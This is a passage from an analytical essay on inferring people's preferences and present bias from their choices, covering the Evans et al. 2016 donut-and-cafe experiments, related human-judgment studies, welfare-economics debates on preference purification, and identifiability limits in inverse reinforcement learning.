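The design did favor temptation in other ways. Telling subjects that the walker was well informed ruled out false beliefs, and the two earlier walks made a simple preference for donuts unlikely. After those two visits to the cafe, a softmax observer with α = 1, deciding whether the walker prefers the cafe or donuts by one unit, would be 88% sure of the cafe. So people accept temptation as an explanation when the main alternatives are unlikely, but this experiment can't show how often they would think of it otherwise.

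One of the options, that the person has eaten at the cafe twice and now wants a change, has no counterpart in the program. It requires utilities that depend on past meals, but the program gives each restaurant the same utilities on every visit. Wanting variety doesn't explain why Alice skipped the nearer donut shop, though.

### Explanations in people's own words

In Experiment 2, people explained the routes in their own words, 31 for Alice's and 40 for Beth's. They saw no earlier walks, and nobody told them that the walker knew which places were open. Evans and colleagues also changed the two problems so that the donut shops on Alice's map could differ in quality and the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed.

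The researchers sorted the answers into four categories: temptation, false belief, preference and other. They then matched the common explanations to conditions on the agent's parameters:

| Explanation | Condition in the program |
|---|---|
| Alice didn't know the nearer donut shop was open | She gives it less than a 15% chance of being open |
| Beth thought the noodle shop was open | She gives it more than an 85% chance of being open |
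| Alice liked the farther donut shop better | It has a higher utility than the nearer one |
| Alice gave in to temptation, or Beth avoided it | The agent is naive, or sophisticated |

Some subjects mentioned temptation without prompting. One wrote of the donut shop that "the temptation was too much to fight". But false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations, and the program also scored them higher.

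The program scores an explanation by averaging the probability of the observed route over all agents that meet the explanation's condition. Temptation scores poorly because most naive agents wouldn't take Alice's route. In the earlier numerical example, a naive agent took it only if the cafe's delayed utility was between 17.5 and 20.8, which has an 11% chance if every value from 0 to 30 is equally likely. By comparison, an agent with no bias would walk to the farther donut shop if it liked that shop best of the three places. The chance of that is one in three if the three utilities are independent and drawn from the same range.

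Evans and colleagues report that the three highest-scoring explanations for each route were the same for people and the program. This is a weak test because there were only four categories and the fourth was "other", so agreement on the top three means only that "other" came last in both cases.

The program's scores are also not quite the probabilities of rival explanations, because the categories overlap. Alice could be both naive and unaware of the nearer shop. The scores leave out how common each condition is, so a subject who thinks most people struggle to walk past a donut shop has good reason to mention temptation more often than one would expect from the program's score.

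The difference between the first two experiments is better evidence for the model than this ranking. When subjects knew that the walker was well informed and had chosen the cafe before, they rated temptation highest. Without that information, they more often suggested a false belief or a preference. A Bayesian observer would shift in the same direction. However, the comparison is imperfect because one group rated a list of explanations while the other wrote their own, and a list can suggest explanations that people would not have thought of.

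### Two donuts and one visit to the cafe

Experiment 3 used the three walks in which the same person eats twice at the donut chain and once at the cafe. Fifty subjects said which of the two the person preferred. Evans and colleagues report that a majority chose the cafe (54%, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points), and they compare this with the program's probability of 0.59.

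The interval appears to be too narrow. If each of the 50 subjects gave one answer, 54% is 27 people, and the standard error is

√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) ≈ 0.07

So 7 points is about one standard error, and a 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from roughly 40% to 68%. Narrowing it to plus or minus 7 points would take about 195 independent answers, or four from each subject. The paper mentions no repeated answers, and four answers from one person would provide less information than one answer from each of four people.

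With the wider interval, the experiment doesn't establish a majority. The chance of getting at least 27 heads in 50 fair coin tosses is about one in three. If the true share were 54%, an experiment would need about 1,200 subjects to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split.

The result does count against the rule that people value most whatever they choose most. If every subject had followed that rule, none would have chosen the cafe. The softmax observer who counts visits only leans towards donuts, and gives the cafe a probability of 27%. If subjects had answered like that observer, the expected number choosing the cafe would have been 13 or 14, and 27% is well below the bottom of the wider interval. Careless answers could hide such a rule only if they were very common. If some subjects counted visits and the rest guessed at random, four out of five would have to be guessing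 for even 40% to choose the cafe.

What the subjects did instead is less clear. Evans and colleagues suggest that the subjects recognized the second walk, which is identical to Beth's, as an attempt to avoid temptation, and used this to infer what the person really valued. If so, the subjects may have treated the donut visits as lapses. *Attitudinal and Behavioral Inference in Social Influence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that inferences from behavior should depend on how much control the person seems to have over it.

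But nobody asked these subjects for their reasons, and in Experiment 2 temptation was not the leading explanation of Beth's route. A simpler rule, that people go to the most trouble for what they like best, would also favor the cafe, because the person walked a long way to get there. An observer could apply this rule without any idea of discounting or self-control. A map with an equally long detour but no donut shop on the short road would help distinguish this rule from reasoning about temptation, because the detour would still suggest a preference for the cafe only under the simpler rule.

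The similarity between 54% and 0.59 also means less than it appears to, because the first is a share of people and the second is a degree of belief. If every subject had reached the program's conclusion and named the more probable preference, all 50 would have said the cafe. The two numbers should match only if people choose each answer with a probability equal to their belief in it, or if differences between people happen to match the program's uncertainty. Asking each subject for a probability would have avoided this problem.

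### Candy, electric shocks and food trucks

Other researchers have compared Bayesian models with human judges more thoroughly, though on agents without systematic biases. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) gave 85 students a set of 47 cards. Each card showed someone's choice between bags of candy, and the chosen bag always contained a candy called X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked X. About half of the students saw sets of electric shocks instead of bags of candy, and judged how well the person tolerated shock X.

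The model adds up the utilities of the items in each bag, assumes softmax choice and applies Bayes' rule. In a small version, each candy has a utility of 1 or 2, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the expected utility of X is 1.40 before the observer sees anything.

| Chosen bag | Rejected bags | Expected utility of X afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 1.40 |
| X and A | B | 1.45 |
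| X | A | 1.51 |
| X | A; B | 1.56 |

If both bags contain X, the choice reveals nothing about it. Taking two candies instead of one reveals only a little, because most people would do that whatever they thought of X. Taking X alone over two other candies is the strongest evidence that someone likes X.

The students' average rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's for candy and 0.90 for shocks. Jern and colleagues also tried a version that used only the probability of each choice if the person liked X best. Its correlation with the students' rankings for candy was −0.51. A person who is offered a single bag is certain to take it, so this version fails by counting a forced choice as excellent evidence that the person likes X best. People evidently consider how likely the choice would have been anyway, as the nested `Infer` does.

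People may instead use simple cues, such as the number of items in the chosen bag. Jern and colleagues listed ten cues and fitted a weight to each. For candy, even all ten cues together fit the judgments less well than the Bayesian model, which had no fitted weights. Two cues were enough to fit better than the model for shocks, at least on the data used for fitting. For 21 of the 39 students in the shock group, one cue was enough, although the best cue varied from student to student. People may therefore reason less like the model when the options are unpleasant. This matters for procrastination because much of it consists of avoiding something unpleasant.

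In another experiment, 30 people compared pairs of choosers. In some pairs, the choosers differed only in how often they had made the same choice. The subjects took repetition as further evidence of liking, which fits the assumption that choices are noisy. If they had expected others always to pick the best option, a repeated choice would have added no evidence. About half of the subjects shown the three restaurant walks named the restaurant the person had visited less often, even though people normally count repeated choices as evidence.

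A good match between a model and human judges doesn't prove that the judges reason like the model. In the earlier study *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum asked 480 people to predict choices between bundles of goods. In one example, John had chosen a vacation with three beach days and four cruise days over one with four beach days and two cruise days. People had to predict whether he would now choose five days of each or eight beach days and two cruise days.

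The answer depends on whether the goods can replace each other, like two brands of cherry soda, or are needed together, like bicycle wheels and a frame. Subjects were sensitive to this difference, as the utility model predicted. But for goods that could replace each other, a crude rule of taking the bundle with the most of the preferred good correlated with their answers at 0.76 to 0.96, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 for the model. For goods needed together, copying the earlier ratio did about as well as the model. Bergen and colleagues found that the utility models were better at capturing how strongly people favored one bundle. The 2016 experiments included only one comparison with a simple rule, which was counting visits.

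Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) ran a more demanding test of false beliefs in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. They showed 16 people short animations of a student looking for lunch. In one, the student walks past a Korean food truck, looks around the corner of a building, sees a Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. Subjects concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had expected to find the Mexican truck around the corner, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

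The researchers' model is a POMDP planner with softmax choice, run backwards to infer beliefs and desires together. They compared it with three simpler models on 73 scenarios. The table gives each model's correlation with the subjects' average ratings:

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Assumes the student knows where every truck is | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Assumes walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
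| Uses only cues from the student's movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Leaving out false beliefs made the model worse at inferring both desires and beliefs, which supports inferring the two jointly. The movement cues matched the full model on beliefs, but only after the researchers fitted them to the subjects' ratings, and they did much worse on desires.

In a second experiment, 176 people saw only the walker's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the walker preferred Afghani food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. If he looked at the north spot, checked the west spot and came back to eat at the north one, subjects inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghani cart was in the west but closed, and the Colombian cart was in the east. The full model's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with their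 judgments, compared with 0.61 for predictions based on movement cues. This is strong evidence that people can use another person's beliefs and preferences to infer facts they cannot see.

However, the researchers left five of the original 78 animated scenarios out of the analysis because the walker's behavior didn't fit the assumption of a rational agent. A model of biased planning would be most useful in those cases. The 2016 experiments are much smaller and less exact, but their participants answered questions about that kind of behavior.

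### Human judgment as a standard

Evans and colleagues used human judges because they had no direct way to know what the walkers valued. They argue that people are experts at inferring preferences when a situation is simple and familiar. Kumar's page describes the judges as a "gold standard" for such cases, because algorithms at the time were so primitive. This has some merit, since people order food for friends and choose presents for relatives, and fairly often learn when they have guessed wrong.

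Human judgments, including mistaken ones, are the right data for describing how people understand one another, but they are only a substitute for the truth when the aim is to find out what someone values. The 2016 paper concludes that its models "supported more accurate preference inferences", but its experiments measured agreement with human judges.

Later writers have sometimes overlooked this difference. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* (2025) says there is considerable evidence that people are adept at inferring preferences from behavior, and cites the experiments with candy and shocks as part of that evidence. Those experiments show that people draw orderly inferences, close to those Bayes' rule gives. But the people who chose the candy were hypothetical, so the students' inferences could not be checked against real preferences.

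A more serious worry is that judges may have the same blind spots as the model. Baker and colleagues end their 2017 paper by suggesting that people "over-attribute rationality" to themselves and others. They think judges are probably reliable about someone walking to get food, which people may well plan efficiently, but less reliable about tasks that people plan badly. Alice's walk fits both cases, because she is looking for food and failing to follow her own plan.

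Suppose that 70 of every 100 people who take Alice's route have given in to temptation and 30 didn't know about the nearer donut shop. Judges who thought people were more rational than they are would usually say that Alice didn't know. The program might also assign that explanation a higher probability, because temptation explains the route only for a narrow range of utilities. The judges' answers would then match the program's, but they would be wrong for most of the people who take the route.

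Judges' own tastes can also affect what they infer about others. Jern and colleagues cite research by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's views of political candidates influenced their guesses about what others thought of the same candidates, even when those people had voted differently. *Prior preferences beneficially influence social and non-social learning* reports simulations in which learners who relied partly on their own preferences did slightly better on average than neutral ones, because most people's tastes are fairly common. But part of the influence remained even after substantial evidence to the contrary. A judge who loves donuts might therefore be too slow to believe that Beth wants to avoid them.

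Appearance can also mislead judges. *Does Control-Related Information Attenuate Biased Self-Control and Moral Perceptions Based on Weight?* (2025) deals with observers who treat body weight as a sign of self-control and, through it, of moral character. Subjects in the 2016 experiments couldn't make this mistake because they saw the walkers only as paths on a map. Anyone using human judges to evaluate inferences about real people would have to guard against it.

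Evans and colleagues recognized the problem and made finding alternatives to human judgment one of their two priorities for further work. Testing the program on simulated agents with known utilities would show whether it can recover those utilities, but only for agents that plan as the program assumes. Predicting a real person's next choice would be an objective test, but Fred's case shows that a model can predict correctly and still be wrong about what he values. A third option, promised earlier in the grant proposal, was to compare the program's inferences with what people say about their own preferences. People presumably know more about their preferences than a stranger does, but Alice might give one answer as she sets out for the cafe and another when standing beside the donut shop.

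## Whose preferences the inferred utilities are

Although Alice's preference changes on the way, the program describes her with a single utility function, U. When Evans and colleagues write that someone prefers the café, they mean that its total undiscounted utility is higher. In the running example, that total is 10 for the café and 0 for the donut.

Treating these numbers as what Alice values requires an argument with three steps:

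1. Her choices come from stable utilities plus a distortion.
2. Hyperbolic discounting is the distortion.
3. Removing the discounting therefore leaves her preferences.

Evans and colleagues say little to defend these steps. They list time inconsistency as a deviation from optimal planning, then model it. Economists and philosophers who study welfare have debated all three steps.

### Whether the utilities are stable

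In the program, U stays the same and only the delay changes, so two choices about the same future meal, made about equally far ahead, should agree apart from noise. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which such choices differed by more than noise. Workers chose a free snack to receive at a set time a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. The delay was close to a week either way, so discounting can't explain much of the difference.

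Adding hunger to the state wouldn't be enough, because a worker's hunger next week doesn't depend on when they choose. The programmer would need to decide whether hungry people mispredict what they will want or really want something different for next week. *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015) calls the misprediction "projection bias" and warns that researchers sometimes confuse such effects with discounting. If hunger changes what people want, though, there is no stable U to recover, even from choices made well in advance.

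### Whether discounting is a mistake

In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin give an example that makes discounting look like a mistake. On February 1, someone can choose between seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 and eight hours on April 15. They say that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours, but that on April 1 most people would put the work off. They admit that welfare is hard to judge here, because a change can help a person as they are at one time and harm them as they are at another. In most situations they favor the "long-run perspective", which is what a fully informed person would want now for their own future behavior.

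The procrastinating agent with k = 2 supports their view. On each of the first five days, it would rather work immediately than on day nine. On day one, working immediately is worth 0.33 to it, and working on day nine is worth 0.11. It waits only because it wrongly expects to work the next day. One can call this a mistake without deciding how much weight the present deserves. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that most of their welfare comparisons are roughly of this kind, with one outcome better from all the person's vantage points.

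It is harder to say whether eating the donut is a mistake. When Alice reaches the shop, she knows how good the donut will be, how she will feel afterwards and what the café offers. She had wrongly predicted what she would do, but her choice now doesn't depend on that prediction. Beth, who predicted everything correctly, also eats the donut when there is no other road. To call the donut a mistake, an observer has to assume that the preferences held at the start of the walk are the right ones.

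Bernheim and Rangel (2008) consider this kind of conflict in *Beyond Revealed Preference*. Some would trust the earlier choice because the person made it away from temptation. Others would trust the later one, arguing that people appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

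Asking Alice which of her choices should count doesn't resolve the question either. She would have to answer before she reached the donut shop, so her answer would be another choice made from a distance. One could then ask whether that choice should count, and so on without end.

A majority vote doesn't work either, because, as Bernheim and Rangel point out, there are many ways to count. The café wins two to one if each step counts equally, since Alice prefers it at the start and after one step, and prefers the donut only after two steps. But if she stood outside the donut shop for ten minutes, counting by time would favor the donut. An unusual situation may also be the one in which a person judges best.

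By their own narrower test, a choice is a mistake if the person misunderstood the options and would choose differently if they understood them. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. The visitors know that traffic comes from the right, and nobody would infer that they want to be hit. By this test, Alice's choice of road was a mistake because she was wrong about where it would lead, but her choice of the donut was not.

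Fred's smoking may be different. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that repeated use of a drug makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction near cues associated with the drug. If this happens to Fred, his choices near cigarettes rest on faulty forecasts, and an observer has a reason to disregard them. That reason comes from neuroscience and could not be found by fitting a discount curve to his smoking.

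Economists still disagree about the right standard. O'Donoghue and Rabin wrote in 2015 that economists had not agreed on a criterion, but predicted that they would come to see the long-run view as the best single criterion. Three years later, Ericson and Laibson listed the question as open. They also chose the term "present-focused" over "present-biased" because "bias" implies that the behavior is a mistake.

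### What remains without the discounting

Even if the extra weight on the present is a mistake, setting k to 0 removes all discounting, not just that extra weight. O'Donoghue and Rabin's long-run standard sets β to 1 but keeps δ, the constant part of the discounting. Suppose someone has the same utilities as Alice but discounts by a constant 30% per step. At the start of the walk, the donut is worth 1.03 to them and the café 0.67, and they prefer the donut at every later point too. The long-run standard keeps this constant discounting and so ranks the donut first, while undiscounted U ranks the café first, although this person would never choose it.

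The hyperbola has no separate parameter for steady impatience, so an observer who uses it can't separate that impatience from the rest of the discounting. Alice's own ranking approaches the undiscounted one as she gets farther away, but she may have to be far away before the two agree. If the café's delayed utility were 12 instead of 20, its total would still beat the donut's, 2 to 0, but Alice would prefer the café only when she was at least ten steps from the donut shop.

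Infante and colleagues have a more basic objection to "preference purification", their term for attempts to work out what people would have chosen without errors of reasoning. They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and that nobody has shown that such an agent exists.

They criticize, among others, a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to an earlier survey, but they are inconsistent. The method fits a model in which people distort probabilities and give losses extra weight, then replaces the fitted distortions with neutral values. Inferring k and then reporting U without it is much the same procedure.

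Infante and colleagues reply that a good fit shows only that people choose as if they had the probabilities wrong. In the experiments that produce these patterns, subjects have just been told the correct probabilities. Similarly, 1/(1 + kd) may describe Alice's choices very well even if she never thinks of an undiscounted value and then shrinks it.

To test whether removing errors would leave a single ranking, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria according to which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is like Joe but has perfect information, memory, reasoning and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. But if reasoning alone doesn't determine how to weigh pleasure against health, he can still take whichever is displayed more prominently without making an error. Similarly,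 perfect self-control would let Alice do whatever she judged best beside the donut shop, but it wouldn't determine what she judged best.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who had defended a form of preference purification, disputed these criticisms in *On the Econ within* (2016). He questions, among other things, the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis. Infante and colleagues describe his main example in their rejoinder, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets. Joe himself can confirm or dispute this, so there is no need to suppose a rational agent inside him.

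They answer that Joe may regret the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had been unable to afford it in the cafeteria, he might have regretted having to eat fruit. The question of which Joe is the real one might also get different answers in front of the mirror and in the cafeteria.

Hausman's argument seems stronger for Fred than for Alice. Fred takes steps to quit but none to make sure he keeps smoking, which is good evidence about which side of the conflict he identifies with. For Alice, the observer sees only her path on a map. Even if she regretted the donut, she would be judging it after the pleasure had ended and the discomfort had begun, and someone who would make the same choice again might also feel that regret.

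Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that purification can do without the inner agent if it relies on structural rationality, roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together. This avoids the doubtful psychology, but it doesn't determine which attitude Alice should change. She could make hers consistent by giving up either the café or the donut.

Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, which they call regularization. An economist studying unemployment might record one home address for someone who has two, because the model allows only one, without claiming that it is the person's true home. An observer could likewise report U as a useful simplification of what Alice wants.

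### What an observer can report

An observer who accepts Alice's long-run view can report one ranking, with the café first. Using undiscounted U for this ranking also requires treating steady impatience as a distortion. An observer who gives both of Alice's views equal standing can report two rankings, each labeled with the time it applies to. An observer could also report only what she would choose at both times.

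Bernheim and Rangel develop a strict version of the third approach. They rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Alice's choices between the café and the donut conflict, so neither ranks above the other. But she prefers either one to going without a meal, both at the start and beside the shop, so the observer can rank both above no meal.

Their rule can leave two options unranked even when a person prefers the same one at different times. Suppose someone gives all future utility half the weight of present utility (β = 0.5 and δ = 1) and can have 4 units of utility tomorrow or 10 in three days. Today they prefer the 10, by 5 to 2, and tomorrow they will still prefer it, by 5 to 4. Now add a third option, 6 units in two days. When that day comes, they will take the 6, because the 10 will be worth only 5 to them. If they are sophisticated, they will foresee this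 tomorrow and take the 4, because the 6 will then be worth only 3 to them. They will have chosen the 4 when the 10 was available, so the rule can't rank the 10 above the 4.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider counting only binding choices made all at once. For problems such as spreading a budget over several years, they prove that the best plan is then the one the person wants at the first moment. This is close to the long-run view if the first period is short. But the proof requires amounts that can be adjusted gradually, so it doesn't apply to a choice between two restaurants.

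The Bayesian inference works the same way whichever report the observer wants, because the observer can calculate any of the three from the posterior. Suppose an observer is 60% sure that a walker is like Alice and 40% sure that she is a consistent person who prefers the farther shop's donuts. Ignoring noise, the observer can report:

| Standard | If the walker is certainly like Alice | If the observer is 60% sure |
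|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted U | Café first | 60% chance that the café comes first |
| Two rankings, each with a time | Café first at the start, donut first beside the shop | 60% chance of café first at the start; donut first beside the shop |
| Only what both views agree on | No ranking | 40% chance that the donut comes first, 60% chance of no ranking |

The same evidence therefore favors the café under one standard but gives it no chance of coming first under another. Evans and colleagues' probability of 0.59, calculated from the three walks, is for undiscounted U.

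More walks could narrow down U and k, but they wouldn't show which row of the table to use. Two observers could agree on all of Alice's parameters and still disagree about what she values. This problem would remain even if the observers knew U exactly, so it is separate from the problem that different utilities can produce the same behavior.

The choice of standard matters most when someone acts on the report. An assistant that used undiscounted U might take Alice down another street to avoid the donut shop. An assistant that used only the preferences shared by both views would have no grounds for doing so unless she asked. With these utilities, the two views agree if k is below about 0.87, because Alice then prefers the café at every point on the road.

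## Whether choices can reveal utilities and biases together

An assistant that steers Alice away from the donut shop for her own good has to be right about both her utilities and her discounting. Her walk alone can't establish either, because several explanations give it some probability. She may be naive, she may not have known that the nearer donut shop was open, or she may have wanted the café and made a mistake.

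Observing more of Alice's walks would help separate some of these explanations. Suppose someone tells her that the nearer shop is open. If she took her earlier route because she didn't know this, she will now go to that shop. If she is naive, she will take the same route as before, and if her choices are mostly noise, her routes will vary from day to day.

Other ambiguities remain no matter how much behavior is observed. When the only road to the café passes the donut shop, naive and sophisticated agents take the same path, so observing more walks can't distinguish them. A parameter is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single out one value. An agent's sophistication isn't identifiable from walks along this road, but it can be if the map also has a detour around the donut shop.

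The scale of the utilities isn't identifiable on any map, because softmax choice depends only on α multiplied by expected utility. An agent with α = 2 that values the café 10 units above the donut behaves exactly like an agent with α = 1 that values it 20 units above. In the 2016 program, only the prior can separate the two. This matters little, because doubling every utility leaves their ranking unchanged.

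It is more serious that an observer may attach utility to the wrong things. Imagine a walker who gains 5 units on stepping onto a bridge and loses 5 on stepping off it. Without discounting, every route across the bridge has the same total as it would for someone who doesn't care about bridges, so the two people walk the same way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the general result for softmax agents with a known, constant rate of discounting. However rich the data, an observer can recover a reward r only up to changes of the form

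r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where β is the weight on the next step and h assigns any number at all to each state. The agent gains h on arriving in a state and loses it on leaving.

The two walkers would behave differently if the city replaced the bridge with a moving walkway that carried people straight across. The bridge lover would still earn 5 units for stepping on, with no step off to cancel them. As Rawat and Rust point out, rewards that fit the same behavior equally well can predict different behavior in a new environment. This undermines a main reason for inferring utilities.

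### Splitting behavior into values and a planner

In these examples the observer knows at least roughly how the agent plans. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) dropped that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, a rule giving the person's action in every state, so the planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. They suppose that the observer already knows the person's policy π perfectly and only has to find the pairs (p, R) for which p(R) = π.

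For any reward function whatever, some planner works. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that returns π no matter what reward function it receives. Fred's smoking, for instance, fits all of these pairs:

| Planner | What Fred values |
|---|---|
| Discounts the future steeply | Health above cigarettes |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Whatever he does (1 for each action he takes, 0 for any other) |
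| Does what Fred does, whatever the rewards | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Anything but what he does (−1 for each action he takes, 0 for any other) |
| Does what a steep discounter with the opposite values would do | Cigarettes above health |

The five pairs predict the same behavior in every situation, including the one with the nicotine patches. Watching Fred in more places doesn't help, because his policy already covers them. This is a problem for an assistant meant to act on his values. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem by Everitt and co-workers to show that, whatever the assistant does, it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall under some reward function that Fred's behavior can't rule out.

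The obvious remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Most people would call the planner that ignores all rewards a cheat, and one might expect a simplicity rule to reject it. It doesn't, for the following reasons:

1. Measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that writes it out.
2. Any pair that fits can produce π with one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". So π is hardly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.
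3. Another short instruction turns π into one of the degenerate pairs, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever π does.
4. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

The pair of utilities and biases that most people would accept probably contains much information that the policy lacks. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The policy contains only the prices. An acceptable pair would also have to specify how much of each price was error, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures explain the same behavior differently, and one person can change their mind about what is rational after hearing an argument, so a short rule seems unlikely to reproduce these judgments.

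This last step is a conjecture. The formal results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the acceptable pair is a single character. But the problem posed by the reversed pair in the bottom row of the table does not depend on the conjecture. A program that picks the lowest score is no longer than one that picks the highest, so simplicity gives almost no reason to think that Fred pursues what he values rather than avoiding it.

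Hardly anyone would make that mistake about Fred, and people often agree about one another's lapses. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these assumptions from behavior alone.

Beliefs raise a similar problem. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behavior only partly identifies an agent's model of the world, so the agent might take any of a range of actions when circumstances change.

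### What the short list of biases assumes

The 2016 program excludes most of the pairs in Fred's table. Every planner on its list favors actions with higher expected utility, and the planners differ only in their noise, discounting, foresight and beliefs. Since α is never negative, the reversed Fred isn't on the list. Utilities lie within fixed limits and are assigned only to restaurants, so no agent can get utility from bridges. The theorem doesn't refute this method, but it does mean that the list and the priors rule out pairs that no amount of data could.

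These assumptions are fairly defensible. All statistical inference needs some assumptions, and few people would deny that others mostly pursue what they value. Psychologists had also documented preference reversals long before anyone wrote the program, so there is independent support for using hyperbolic discounting to explain Alice's choices.

Experiments on discounting have to assume what their subjects value, usually that they prefer more money to less. That assumption is safe for money, but an observer can't assume how much someone values cigarettes when that is what the observer wants to find out.

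When utilities and biases are inferred together from choices, even a lot of data may not correct a poor prior. In most statistical problems it would, as long as the prior didn't rule out the truth. Suppose Fred either likes smoking or would rather quit but discounts the future steeply, and each explanation gives him a 99% chance of smoking on any day. However long an observer watches whether he smokes, the probability they assign to each explanation will stay where it started, whether that was 50% or 90%.

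The nicotine patches break the tie in favor of the discounter, but only if the list contains no contented smoker who buys patches to please his family. Adding such a smoker would weaken the inference, as adding a fourth kind of person did in the deadline example. Asking Fred might help, but the observer would then have to assume something about how honestly and accurately he describes himself. The observer can at least report how much the conclusion changes when the list gets longer.

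### When the observer knows the discounting

Even if the list is right and the observer knows the agent's k, noise and type, unlimited data can't in general reveal the utilities. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved this in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

The running example is a gym membership. Buying it has a utility of −1, exercising one step later has a utility of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a utility of 30. Going home is worth 0 at any point. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so a naive agent buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the agent goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys. A third type, called resolute, sticks to its original plan and exercises.

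Call the naive agent Nina, and compare her with Omar, who has the same discounting but different utilities. Omar rather enjoys signing up for things, slightly dislikes exercise and gets no benefit from it. (His numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper.)

| | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of buying | −1 | 1 |
| Utility of exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Utility of the benefit | 30 | 0 |
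| Value of buying, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total of buying and exercising | 13 | 0 |

Nina and Omar both buy memberships and go home. If they are equally noisy, their choices have the same probabilities at every step, so no record of those choices at this gym could distinguish the two people. Yet without discounting, Nina would do best to exercise, while Omar would do best to buy the membership and never use it. An assistant that got them both to the gym would help Nina a great deal but not Omar.

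Skalse and Abate show that this problem is very common. They consider tasks that must end within a limited number of steps, and assume only that the agent's actions affect the chance of reaching some later state. For any utility function in such a task, another produces the same behavior under the agent's own discounting, but different behavior under any discounting that gives the next step a different relative weight. The two utility functions differ by something like the bridge lover's gains and losses, adjusted for how discounting changes with delay. So even watching Nina forever may not reveal what she would do if she didn't discount.

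The theorem applies when utility can attach to any step. Restrictions like those in the 2016 program can remove the ambiguity. If the observer knows that the membership costs Nina one unit, her choice probabilities fit only a utility of −16 for exercising and 30 for its benefit. Knowing the price isn't enough for a sophisticated agent, who stays at home. Any benefit fits her behavior as long as the disutility of exercising is one unit more than half the benefit.

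New options can also help tell Nina and Omar apart. Suppose someone offers each of them a free session tomorrow that they can't cancel. It is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to Nina and −0.5 to Omar, so she accepts and he declines. Rawat and Rust likewise suggest experiments that change the subjects' environment. Economists have also worked out when ordinary records are enough to tell such people apart.

### When the real agent isn't on the list

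Every inference so far assumes that one of the candidate models matches the real person. In a 2017 essay on misspecification, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but small errors in its other assumptions might make it predict fewer than 99 correctly.

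The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose the "enjoys boredom" model gives boring work a 99% chance every day, including the last, and the model with the right goal gives the actual behavior some fixed probability each day. The right model fits better only if that fixed probability is above about 94.5%. A rough but correct account of someone's long-term plan can easily give a lower probability than that.

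Steinhardt and Evans also worry that the available data often consist of brief records of many people rather than long records of each. Such data make preference reversals hard to detect. Suppose 70% of diners surveyed at noon intend to have salad, and 40% of a similar group order it in the evening. The share of diners who planned to have salad but ordered something else could be anywhere from 30% to 60%, depending on how many others switched to salad.

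The thesis *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) proves that a model can be better than another at predicting actions but worse at inferring preferences. Its example has two possible preferences, three possible actions and nine observed actions. One model gives the observed actions four times the probability that the other does, but it gives the true preferences a probability of only 0.125, compared with 0.148 for the other model. This happens because both models wrongly assume that the two preferences are equally common, when one is twice as common in the data. With the right proportions, the better predictor is also better at inferring preferences. So predictive accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model infers preferences mainly when something else in the model is wrong, as is usually the case in practice.

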